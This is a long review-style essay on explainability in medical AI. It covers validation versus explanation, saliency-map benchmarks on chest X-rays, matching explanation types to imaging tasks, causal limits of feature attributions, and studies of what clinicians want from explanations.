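They imagine a tool that predicts whether a patient can leave hospital without being readmitted within 48 hours. It gives the same prediction for two patients. One lives near the hospital and has good insurance, while the other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care. A mistake would be more dangerous for the second patient, so a doctor might reasonably discharge only the first. The doctor can record that reason without knowing how the tool reached either prediction.

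### The argument and the evidence it needs

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. Doctors may responsibly use a treatment they cannot explain if good evidence shows that it works for patients like theirs.
2. Researchers can gather evidence of the same kind about a diagnostic model.
3. Current methods cannot reliably explain a complex model's single predictions, and insisting on a simpler model may cost accuracy and so harm patients.
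4. Therefore, a hospital may responsibly use a well-tested model without such explanations, and it may harm patients by insisting on them.

The claim about accuracy in the third premise is the easiest to dispute. Blackman and Veerapen defend it by pointing out that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. But a hospital has to choose among the models that engineers have built, and the opaque one may not be more accurate. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model did about as well as the opaque models it was compared with.

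The second premise is demanding because researchers must first test the model on patients from other hospitals (external validation). Many developers have not done this even for pneumonia. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that several studies reporting good accuracy used internal data or one organisation's past records, and that only a few used external data.

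The next step is a trial in which doctors act on the predictions, because an accurate model may not change anything in practice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a program in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than the human dispatchers and was faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without them.

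Both sides can use this result. The program gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this could have made dispatchers hesitate to rely on them. But no study has examined why they hesitated, and the relatively high number of false alarms may also have contributed. A defender of the reliability view can add that the trial worked as a test, since it showed that the program as installed was not helping.

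Hospitals also have to keep testing. Theunissen and Browning note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from the company Epic to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. They think this was defensible when doctors knew so little about the disease. Eight months later the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and relying on the same untested program was much riskier.

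Finally, the hospital must know under what conditions the evidence holds. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, report that clinicians using a sepsis detector did not need it to interpret the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. The clinicians wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

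### When the model moves to a new hospital

A drug is chemically the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs can vary between hospitals. Theunissen and Browning give the example of Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease. Engineers trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs, and it was about 90 per cent accurate. In clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre. The program was far less effective there, sometimes could not read the image, and became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

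Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that doctors can anticipate them if developers are open about both. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would check whether a drug trial had included similar patients. An explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, since a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

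They are right about the eye program. A test in an ordinary clinic would have revealed the problem with the lighting, which a saliency map would not have improved. Pulse oximeters also support their view. These devices estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and their basic principle is well understood. Yet they often overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin, and researchers had to take measurements on such patients to learn how large the error was.

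Comparing patients with the training data works less well for differences that nobody thought to record. A doctor couldn't learn from a table of ages and ethnicities that a network relies on one hospital's watermark. An engineer who examined what the network responds to might discover this before a second hospital used it.

Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about trials, which are slow and expensive and often fail. If an explanation shows that a model is clinically implausible, developers can discard it before a trial begins. This is a good reason for developers to use explanations, though it does not show that a doctor needs one for every patient.

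### When the doctor disagrees

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient probably doesn't have pneumonia, but an opaque model diagnoses it. One paper Blackman and Veerapen review calls this situation "rationally irresolvable", because the doctor has no reasons from the model to compare with their own.

That claim is too strong, because a doctor can use a model's test results to work out how much its output should change the probability of a disease. Suppose the doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25. The model detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 20 per cent of patients without it. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, giving 1.125, or a probability of about 53 per cent.

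But this calculation assumes that the model has given the doctor new evidence. If the model and the doctor both rely on the same faint shadow on the X-ray, the doctor will count it twice and end up too confident. Knowing which evidence the model used would help prevent this, but overall accuracy figures do not provide that information.

Blackman and Veerapen give another reply, about treatment recommendations. They argue that a doctor with other relevant knowledge can combine it with the model's output even without an explanation, and that a doctor with none could not judge an explanation anyway. This argument leaves out doctors who know enough to spot an error but not enough to work out the right answer. Few doctors could estimate the pneumonia patient's risk to two decimal places, but most would know that asthma should not make it safer to send a patient home.

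Whether doctors catch more errors when they see explanations is a separate question. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, are more hopeful. They argue that even an approximate explanation can help users understand how a model behaves.

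### When the patient objects

Blackman and Veerapen argue that patients can consent to treatment and challenge a decision without an explanation of the model. Doctors already treat people for idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and make diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. Nobody thinks these patients are unable to consent. If a human makes the final decision, the patient can question that person.

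Theunissen and Browning report a case in which this went badly. A woman had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when staff told her that a system predicted another round would make the cancer less likely to return. The staff could not say what data the system had been trained on, which cancers it was most reliable for or when it had last been evaluated. She found them very pushy, although she had good reason to weigh a lower risk of recurrence against more months of misery.

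This case mainly lacked information about testing, which the reliability view already requires. The staff also needed to accept that the choice was hers, and explaining the network would not have persuaded them of that.

A patient who suspects a mistake in their own case needs information about that case. Suppose the hospital's records wrongly say that a patient with low oxygen has asthma. The model returns 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the hospital sends them home. The patient could find the mistake by seeing the two inputs, but not by learning that the model is well calibrated. The hospital can show the patient both inputs without explaining how the model combines them. If the model used thousands of inputs, the patient would also need to know which ones mattered.

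### When there are not enough beds

Rueda and colleagues criticize London's view as it applies to allocating scarce resources, such as livers for transplant. If justice is only a matter of good outcomes, accuracy matters most, because it helps doctors use each liver where it will do the most good. But people also care whether the procedure is fair. Rueda and colleagues argue that a fair procedure requires accountability, transparency and protection against bias, and that an unexplainable algorithm threatens all three.

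Suppose a hospital has one bed left and two pneumonia patients with low oxygen. The model scores the patient without asthma at 0.25 and the patient with asthma at 0.15, so the first gets the bed. If the second patient asks why and hears only that the model is very accurate, they have nothing to dispute. Learning that asthma lowered their score would give them something specific to challenge, and any lung specialist would support them.

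*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects the argument that AI must be explainable because people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. It replies that people need reasons for the policy behind those decisions, which a hospital can give without explaining the model. For example, a hospital could say that it gives beds to the patients most likely to die, that it estimates that risk with a tested model, and that anyone may appeal.

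This would satisfy some patients, and it might even expose the fault if someone asked "most likely to die under what care?" But an appeal panel that saw only the scores would have no obvious reason to ask. The legal scholar Price makes roughly the right distinction in the review *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (2025). Price thinks that people need to understand decisions where procedural justice is at stake, but that many medical systems may fall outside that group and could reasonably trade understanding for performance.

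### When something goes wrong

Critics also doubt that a doctor can be responsible for a decision that rests on a prediction they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors are already responsible for using MRI scanners. Few could fully explain how one works, they say, but doctors understand enough to stay in control. By contrast, Cinà and colleagues note that only specialists may operate radiography equipment, because its users must know something about how it works and how it can fail.

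McCradden and Stedman hold that a doctor is responsible for weighing the prediction against everything else they know, and for writing down why they acted. That seems right when there is plenty of other evidence, but it is harder to do when the model's advantage is that it detects something no doctor can see. Overruling the model may then mean ignoring the best evidence available, but a doctor who follows it can give little reason except that it is usually right. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) uses the term "liability sinks" for doctors who end up absorbing the blame for such systems.

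Some recent papers propose a middle position. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a model's better statistics can create a legal duty to use it only if regulators have approved it, institutions have endorsed it, and its operation is transparent. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that developers should pursue justifiability instead of explainability. Like Freiesleben and König, they distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons for it. A doctor may have good reasons for following a prediction even if nobody can say what produced it.

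### Testing the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model would do very well in validation, since its predicted risks match the death rates among past patients. External validation might not reveal anything wrong either, because the model will also be accurate at other hospitals if they send patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

A trial that used the score to decide who is admitted could reveal the danger. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the usual care and another 1,000 are sent home or admitted to hospital according to their scores. Suppose each group includes 100 people with low oxygen and asthma, 40 of those 100 would die if sent home, and the policy makes no difference to anyone else.

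| Patients in each group | Deaths with usual care | Deaths when doctors follow the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with low oxygen and asthma | 15 | 40 |
| 900 others | 131 | 131 |
| All 1,000 | 146 | 171 |

The policy kills 25 people, but the researchers could miss this harm. Even if the policy had no effect, about one trial in eight would produce a difference in total deaths at least this large by chance, so the result would be inconclusive by the usual standards. Among patients with both low oxygen and asthma, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers would have to think to analyse those patients separately, and looking at the model's four risks would have given them a reason to do so.

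Supporters of explanation can therefore argue that reading the table would have alerted people to the danger before anyone died. It would also have made the trial more informative, they can argue, or shown that running the trial was unethical.

London has a strong reply, which he made about the real asthma case. According to Theunissen and Browning, he holds that the model correctly predicted deaths among people who received the usual care, and that the mistake was to use it for a different decision. Someone who took the reliability view seriously would not have let the hospital send patients home based on this validation, because nobody had tested the model for that purpose. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a list of influential inputs would have helped much. It would have put asthma at the top and left the doctors as puzzled as before, since the model had no input for intensive care.

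Still, doctors puzzled by the odd number beside asthma are likely to ask about it, and someone at the hospital knew the answer. The reliability view rules out the dangerous use, but applying it depends on people noticing that predicting who will die under hospital care is different from predicting who would be safe at home. The hospital in the example did not notice the difference, and the asthma number was its best chance to do so.

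London also suggests that if the records included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But this hospital's records include too few patients with asthma who went without intensive care, and no ethics committee would let the hospital send more of them home to collect the data. For these patients, the doctors have to rely on what they know about asthma.

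## How the diagnostic problem changes what must be explained

The pneumonia model returns a risk of death, which the hospital uses to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. Other diagnostic programs return an outline on a scan, a diameter, an age or a cancer stage, and the doctor's next step is different for each. A doctor about to drain air from a patient's chest wants to know where the air is, while a surgeon deciding whether to operate on an aorta wants to know how wide it is.

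Developers mostly use the same methods anyway. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) criticises explanation techniques for not varying with the type of scan or the task. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 used only post-hoc explanation methods, and more than half of those 305 presented the explanation as some kind of visualisation.

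### Four kinds of explanation for a scan

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Medical Imaging*, a 2026 perspective in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Savage, Sulam and colleagues propose matching the explanation to the task. They distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | What it gives the doctor | A task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The place of the abnormality, as a box, an outline or a saliency map | Planning a biopsy or an operation |
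| Quantitative | A measurement | Deciding whether an aorta has passed a size threshold |
| Semantic | A named feature, such as growth into the lining of the lung | Staging a cancer |
| Example-based | Similar images with known answers | Estimating a child's bone age |

*Explainable AI for medical image analysis* (Brás, Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) groups explanations differently, sorting them by form into visual, example-based, textual and concept-based. It has no separate category for measurements. Savage and colleagues include one because many decisions depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold.

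In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. On an X-ray, the only sign may be a faint line near the edge of the lung. If a program reports a pneumothorax and outlines the air, the doctor can check that spot for the line. If the program instead showed five similar X-rays of other patients, those would not help the doctor place a drain.

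A single abnormality can also raise different questions at successive steps. During a colonoscopy, a program can draw a box around a possible polyp. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial in 12 English hospitals in which such a program raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 48.4 to 56.6 per cent. The box is enough for this task because the doctor can look at the polyp. The doctor must then decide whether the polyp is a kind that can become cancerous, and the box doesn't help with that because it only shows where the polyp is. In another evaluation that Baydili and colleagues cite, a program that classified polyps was right 71.6 per cent of the time, while experienced doctors were right 75.2 per cent of the time. A doctor who disagrees with such a program would want to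 know which features of the polyp it responded to.

For a widened aorta, the useful explanation is a measurement that the doctor can check. Suppose a hospital refers patients for surgery at 5.5 cm and a program reports exactly that. A colour overlay on the aorta would add nothing, but a line showing where the program measured could change the decision. The aorta is roughly a tube, and a slice tilted by an angle θ cuts it in an ellipse whose longest diameter is

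measured width = true width / cos θ

If the measurement line is tilted by 25 degrees, an aorta 5.0 cm wide measures 5.5 cm. A doctor who can see the line can notice the tilt and measure again.

A bone-age estimate is harder to explain by pointing to part of the image. Doctors estimate how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand, traditionally by comparing it with an atlas of reference images. The estimate depends on many bones at once, and they may all be normal. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend explaining it with similar cases or counterfactual images. Suppose a program estimates 10.2 years and shows five hands with known bone ages of 9.5, 10, 10, 10.5 and 11. The doctor can compare them with the child's hand, much as they would use the atlas. If the program averaged those five ages to get 10.2, the hands are also a faithful explanation of its estimate. If a separate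 search found them afterwards, they are evidence about the child's hand but may not have affected the estimate.

Lung cancer staging needs several kinds of explanation together. The stage combines the size and local spread of the tumour (T), its spread to lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant organs (M). Savage and colleagues propose that a program mark the tumour, any suspicious lymph nodes and possible deposits in bone, measure the tumour and nodes, and state whether the tumour has invaded the lining of the lung. A 2.8 cm tumour is normally T1 but becomes T2 if it has invaded that lining, so a program could outline and measure the tumour accurately and still give the wrong stage.

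Semantic explanations also require care about what they explain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a method that starts with example images that have a feature, such as a spiky tumour margin, and others that lack it. Engineers fit a linear classifier to the network's internal values for the two sets to find a direction that represents the feature. They then calculate the fraction of cases in which moving the values in that direction raises the score for cancer. A fraction of 0.8 would show that the network is usually sensitive to spiky margins, but not that a particular patient's tumour has one.

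### Saliency maps as locators

Saliency maps are the most common way to show where an abnormality is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to recognise a pneumothorax or pneumonia from chest X-rays, then compared the maps with outlines or boxes marking the disease, on test sets of 1,068 and 1,486 images.

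They treated each pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the marked region that the map highlights. Highlighting more of the image raises recall but usually lowers precision, so they summarised the trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map.

The low baseline was a single image, the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation data, used for every patient. It shows where the disease tends to be but contains no information about the individual patient. The high baseline came from networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

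| Locator | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average location for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, beat the average location. For pneumothorax, three others were statistically indistinguishable from the average location and four were significantly worse. XRAI failed the researchers' randomisation test, but its maps located disease better with the trained network than with the random one, so they depended partly on what the network had learned.

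The comparison with the specialised networks was uneven, since those networks were trained on the marked regions and the classifiers only on a label for each image. This matters little to a doctor who needs a location, and for that purpose Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate the disease. *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training* reports that specialised detectors also still outperform general-purpose models that learn from images and text together.

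Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods, of which Grad-CAM generally did best. They counted a hit when the brightest point of a map, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent lower than the radiologists', even though the comparison left out images in which the network missed the finding. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

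Accurate detection did not ensure an accurate saliency map. The network recognised medical devices such as tubes and wires very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but the brightest point on the map from Grad-CAM, the saliency method, landed on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Saporta and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the errors.

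Some findings have no precise location. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did. The radiologists' hit rate was only about 51 per cent, so the experts disagreed about where the finding was. Saporta and colleagues excluded pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis rather than a finding on an X-ray.

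Results on other scans conflict. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced each map. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. But *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the lesion in 91 per cent of 912 lung images. The networks and scans differed, and a map of a whole scan must also highlight the right slice, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. A good result for one kind of scan may therefore not hold for another.

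Some developers have become more careful about what they claim. The paper on *MammoDiff*, a program for mammograms, avoids the word "localisation" for the program's maps because no radiologist had outlined the lesions for comparison.

### A correct map that misses the disease

These tests measure whether a map finds the disease. A map can fail them and still be a correct account of the prediction, because the network may have responded to something else. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A tube on an X-ray is therefore strong evidence of a pneumothorax, but most of the tube may lie outside the marked region.

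In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) built a network that cuts an X-ray into 64 squares and scores each square without using the others. The network averages the scores and converts the average, Z, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)). A map of the scores is therefore faithful by construction at the level of squares, but how the network computes each square's score remains opaque.

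Suppose an X-ray has only four squares. The one with the chest tube scores +6, the one with the edge of the collapsed lung scores +1, and the others score −2 and −1. The average is +1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent. The map correctly shows the tube as the main reason. If another patient had the same collapsed lung but no tube, and the first square scored 0 instead of +6, the average would be −0.5 and the probability 38 per cent. The network would probably miss this patient, who needs the diagnosis most because nobody has treated the lung yet.

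Wienholt and colleagues show a real X-ray that their networks wrongly diagnosed as a pneumothorax, on which all four saliency methods highlighted the chest tube. Those maps are useless to a doctor placing a drain, but they show an engineer checking the networks what he or she needs to see.

They make the same point with an imaginary dataset in which every X-ray of a fracture carries the letter R and all the rest carry an L. A network could be highly accurate by reading the letters. A method that highlighted the letter would never find a fracture, while one that highlighted bones at random would sometimes find one by luck and so score better.

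On real X-rays, the brightest point of their map was inside the radiologists' outline 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network and 81.4 per cent for a radiologist. Some misses occurred because the network failed to detect the disease, not because it relied on a shortcut like the tube. With an enlarged heart, a radiologist marks the whole heart, while a network may need only its edge.

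Some evidence has no location that a map could show. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that networks trained on mammograms from one manufacturer have learned characteristics of that manufacturer's images. These characteristics can affect the entire image, and Wienholt and colleagues say their maps tend to look uniform in such cases. Their network also did worse than an ordinary one on pneumonia, but improved with larger squares. This suggests that some evidence for pneumonia lies in the relation between distant parts of the image.

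### Predictions of what will happen

When a model predicts whether a disease will get worse, there is no lesion to highlight, because the worsening has not happened yet. Baydili and colleagues contrast the search for polyps with the care of inflammatory bowel disease, where doctors want to know whether an inactive disease will flare up again and which treatment would prevent it. They find that programs for grading inflammation in ulcerative colitis are relatively mature, while those that predict outcomes or help select treatments remain largely experimental.

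Doctors usually ask next what they could change. A feature attribution does not show the effect of a treatment, although it seems to answer their question.

In the pneumonia example, low oxygen had the largest share of the patient's score, and with normal oxygen the score would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. A doctor may be able to bring the reading up to normal within minutes by giving the patient oxygen through a mask. The model would then return 0.06, but the infection would be as bad as before. The figure of 0.06 comes from past patients with asthma who arrived with normal oxygen, mostly because their lungs were still working well. In the notation of causal inference,

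P(death | oxygen normal) ≠ P(death | do(oxygen normal))

The left side is the death rate among patients whose oxygen was normal when staff measured it. The right side is what the death rate would be if someone made patients' oxygen normal. A model fitted to records estimates the left side, but the doctor needs to know the right side. The two can be equal in special cases, but the attribution doesn't show whether this is one of them.

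Even a perfect estimate of risk would not show who benefits from treatment. Suppose two patients with colitis each have a 40 per cent risk of a flare-up, and a marker of inflammation has the largest attribution for both. A stronger drug would cut the first patient's risk to 15 per cent and the second's to 38 per cent. To decide whether the drug is worth its side effects, the doctor needs to know those reductions of 25 and 2 percentage points. Estimating them requires a trial, or patient records and defensible assumptions about why some past patients got the drug and others did not.

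Some next steps require less. If the doctor will only check high-risk patients more often, a well-calibrated risk may be enough.

### A choice among several diseases

A doctor seeing a breathless patient may be considering several diseases and want to know what distinguishes them. Suppose there are three candidates. The table shows, with invented figures, the share of patients with each disease who have each finding.

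| Finding | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sharp pain on one side | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The patient has all three findings. If the diseases were equally likely beforehand, and the findings are independent within each disease, multiplying down the columns gives 0.216, 0.009 and 0.108. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 65 per cent for pneumonia, 3 per cent for heart failure and 32 per cent for a clot.

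The pain triples the odds of pneumonia relative to heart failure but halves them relative to a clot, so whether it supports pneumonia depends on the alternative diagnosis. An ordinary attribution for "pneumonia" would have to give the pain a single number, so it could not show both effects. Breathlessness is the patient's main complaint, but it does not help distinguish between these diagnoses.

Heart failure is already unlikely, so the useful comparison is between pneumonia and a clot. The fever is the only finding that favours pneumonia over a clot. If the patient turned out to have no fever, the probability of a clot would rise to 76 per cent. A doctor who sees this knows to take the temperature again, and may order a scan for a clot anyway, since a clot can kill.

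Contrasts cover only the diseases on the list. If the patient has a fourth disease that the program has no label for, the diagnosis can be wrong even though every comparison in the table is correct. To catch the error, the doctor would have to notice a finding that none of the three listed diseases explains well, and a program that reports only how those diseases compare with one another would not draw attention to it.

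### Evidence for the matches

Most of the matches in Savage and colleagues' framework rest on expert judgement. Using measurements to explain a diagnosis of aortic disease, or similar images to explain a bone age estimate, is sensible given what doctors do next, but this reasoning is not experimental evidence that doctors make better decisions with the matching explanation than with another. The framework covers only imaging, so the suggestions here about risk prediction and differential diagnosis go beyond it and rest on reasoning about the diagnostic questions themselves.

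Localisation has the most evidence, and much of it is negative. Arun, Saporta and their colleagues showed that saliency maps often locate abnormalities poorly on chest X-rays. They did not test whether an accurate outline helps a doctor treat a collapsed lung.

*AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compares two of the four kinds. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, a simulated program either drew a box around the suspicious area of a chest X-ray or showed prototype images. The framework implies that the better format changes with the task, but an experiment on chest X-rays alone cannot show this. Researchers would have to test both formats on at least two tasks, such as pneumothorax and bone age, and check whether the advantage of boxes over prototype images shrinks or reverses.

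Doctors' ratings are weaker evidence. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box combined with a written report to the other formats tested. This fits the idea that location and named features are useful together, but half the participants also trusted false diagnoses. *Evaluating Explainability* proposes first checking whether explanations are consistent, plausible and faithful, which researchers can do with existing data, and then measuring usefulness by having people perform the task. Few studies have measured usefulness this way. Of the 193 cancer-imaging studies in Fotopoulos and colleagues' review that validated their explanations, only 10 relied on quantitative metrics, and most of the rest asked experts or users.

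*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper by Guo, Ustun and a co-author, argues that researchers should first choose a specific use for each explanation, then design and evaluate it for that use. The paper formalises this approach with statistical decision theory. For the aorta, the use is referring the right patients for surgery. Showing the measurement line would be valuable for patients near 5.5 cm, where a tilted line can change the decision, but nearly worthless for a patient at 3 cm.

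### Whether the task changes what an explanation is

On van Fraassen's theory, the doctor's next step helps determine which question an explanation must answer, so a box and a diameter answer different questions. Someone who puts faithfulness first would say that the task affects only which true account is useful.

The second position is right about accounts of the computation, but many of the framework's explanations are about something else. Suppose a hospital uses one network to detect a pneumothorax and another to outline it, as Arun and colleagues' advice would suggest. The second network could outline the pneumothorax perfectly on an X-ray where the first responded only to the chest tube. The outline gives the doctor the evidence she needs about the patient's lung, but it doesn't explain the first network's prediction, so changing the task has changed what is being explained.

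If the aorta program measures the width and compares it with 5.5 cm, the width is both a medical reason for the referral and a step in the computation. If the outline and the diagnosis come from two separate networks, the screen should make that clear. Otherwise, doctors will take the outline to be the reason for the diagnosis.

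## What clinicians, patients and developers ask for

A doctor, a patient and an engineer may want different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers have mostly studied this through interviews and questionnaires, which show what people want, but that may not be what helps them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI system performs, in a controlled study of 272 participants. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions. They decided better when told how the system had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the system was wrong but confident. Yet they did not report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the benefit.

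### What clinicians say they want

Physicians wanted explanations from diagnostic programs long before hospitals used machine learning. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) cites early work by Teach and Shortliffe, who found that both physicians and non-physicians most wanted a diagnostic program to explain its decisions. Both groups put avoiding wrong diagnoses among the least important properties, perhaps because they took accuracy for granted. In 2019, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency clinicians about machine-learning models. These clinicians wanted to know which inputs had driven a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

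Most surveyed physicians still want AI results explained. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), a survey of about 440 physicians with intensive care experience, 64 per cent totally agreed that AI results must always be comprehensible to the treating physician, and another 23 per cent rather agreed. Of the 33 physicians whom Wagner and Schlippe surveyed, 88 per cent thought it important that AI explains its diagnosis. Neither statement specifies what the physician should be able to understand, so those who agreed could have been thinking of the model's arithmetic, the patient's lungs or the hospital's tests.

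*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of explanation in a task much like the one in the pneumonia example. The models used clinical data, blood tests and chest X-rays to predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needed hospital care or could go home. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each judged ten real cases. For every case they saw a list of SHAP values, a small decision tree built by AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, a readable model made of linked probabilities. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

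SHAP was the favourite overall, but preferences differed by specialty. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72 per cent of cases, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44 per cent and the decision tree in 36 per cent. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors use in their heads. Bergomi and colleagues gave each case to one clinician from each specialty, and no pair's ratings reached the usual threshold for moderate agreement, so one doctor's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to a colleague's.

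The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions each clinician saw were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions, so even if they accepted all five correct ones, they accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and many of these cases may have been borderline. The clinicians gave no answer before they saw the explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to their agreement. It does show that doctors can say an explanation helps them decide while accepting most of the wrong predictions that come with it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a wider pattern in which explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from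 bad.

The preference for SHAP may also depend on the alternatives. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested three versions of a system's advice on ordering blood products before surgery, with 63 surgeons and physicians. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 2.97 with the bare result, 3.63 with SHAP values, and 4.08 with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. They apparently wanted an explanation of what the numbers meant for the patient. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared responses from the general public and medical students. In that study, an explanation's format often mattered more than its content, and much of the apparent preference for one method came from a preference for text.

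The explanation clinicians want also depends on their work. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews held in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output within their existing routines. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. An AI expert might report that the pneumonia model is well calibrated, but a clinician would still want to know whether to admit the patient. The clinicians also built their own working knowledge of a system by experimenting with it. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors.

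### Specialists, generalists and nurses

Emergency doctors' liking for decision trees fits their work as generalists, who must sort many kinds of patient quickly. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists, who are specialists, instead wanted to know how conservative or liberal a prostate cancer diagnosis tool was in its decisions and what data its developers had trained it on.

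This seems to conflict with *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), a review that found health professionals least interested in the stage before a model makes its prediction. Of its 16 articles on explainability, 14 stressed explanations given after the prediction and only three discussed the earlier stage. These counts depend partly on what interviewers asked. The timing may also matter, since a pathologist deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how it generally behaves, while one examining a slide has a single result to assess.

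Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. A senior nurse said junior staff were "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Another nurse wanted less explanation for moving a patient to a different bed than for diagnosing pneumonia that could be confused with chronic lung disease. A junior nurse wanted alerts to name sepsis as the likely cause instead of reporting only a temperature or heart rate. One doctor asked for confidence intervals. These are individual views from a small sample and do not show that nurses and doctors differ as groups.

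### Clinicians who put accuracy first

Some clinicians care less about explanations than the surveys imply. Rahman and colleagues showed their participants a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. In one scenario the warning was correct, but two explanation methods gave different reasons for it. One method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's factors matched that sign. This did not trouble most participants. Six of the 14 expressed more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would examine the patient anyway.

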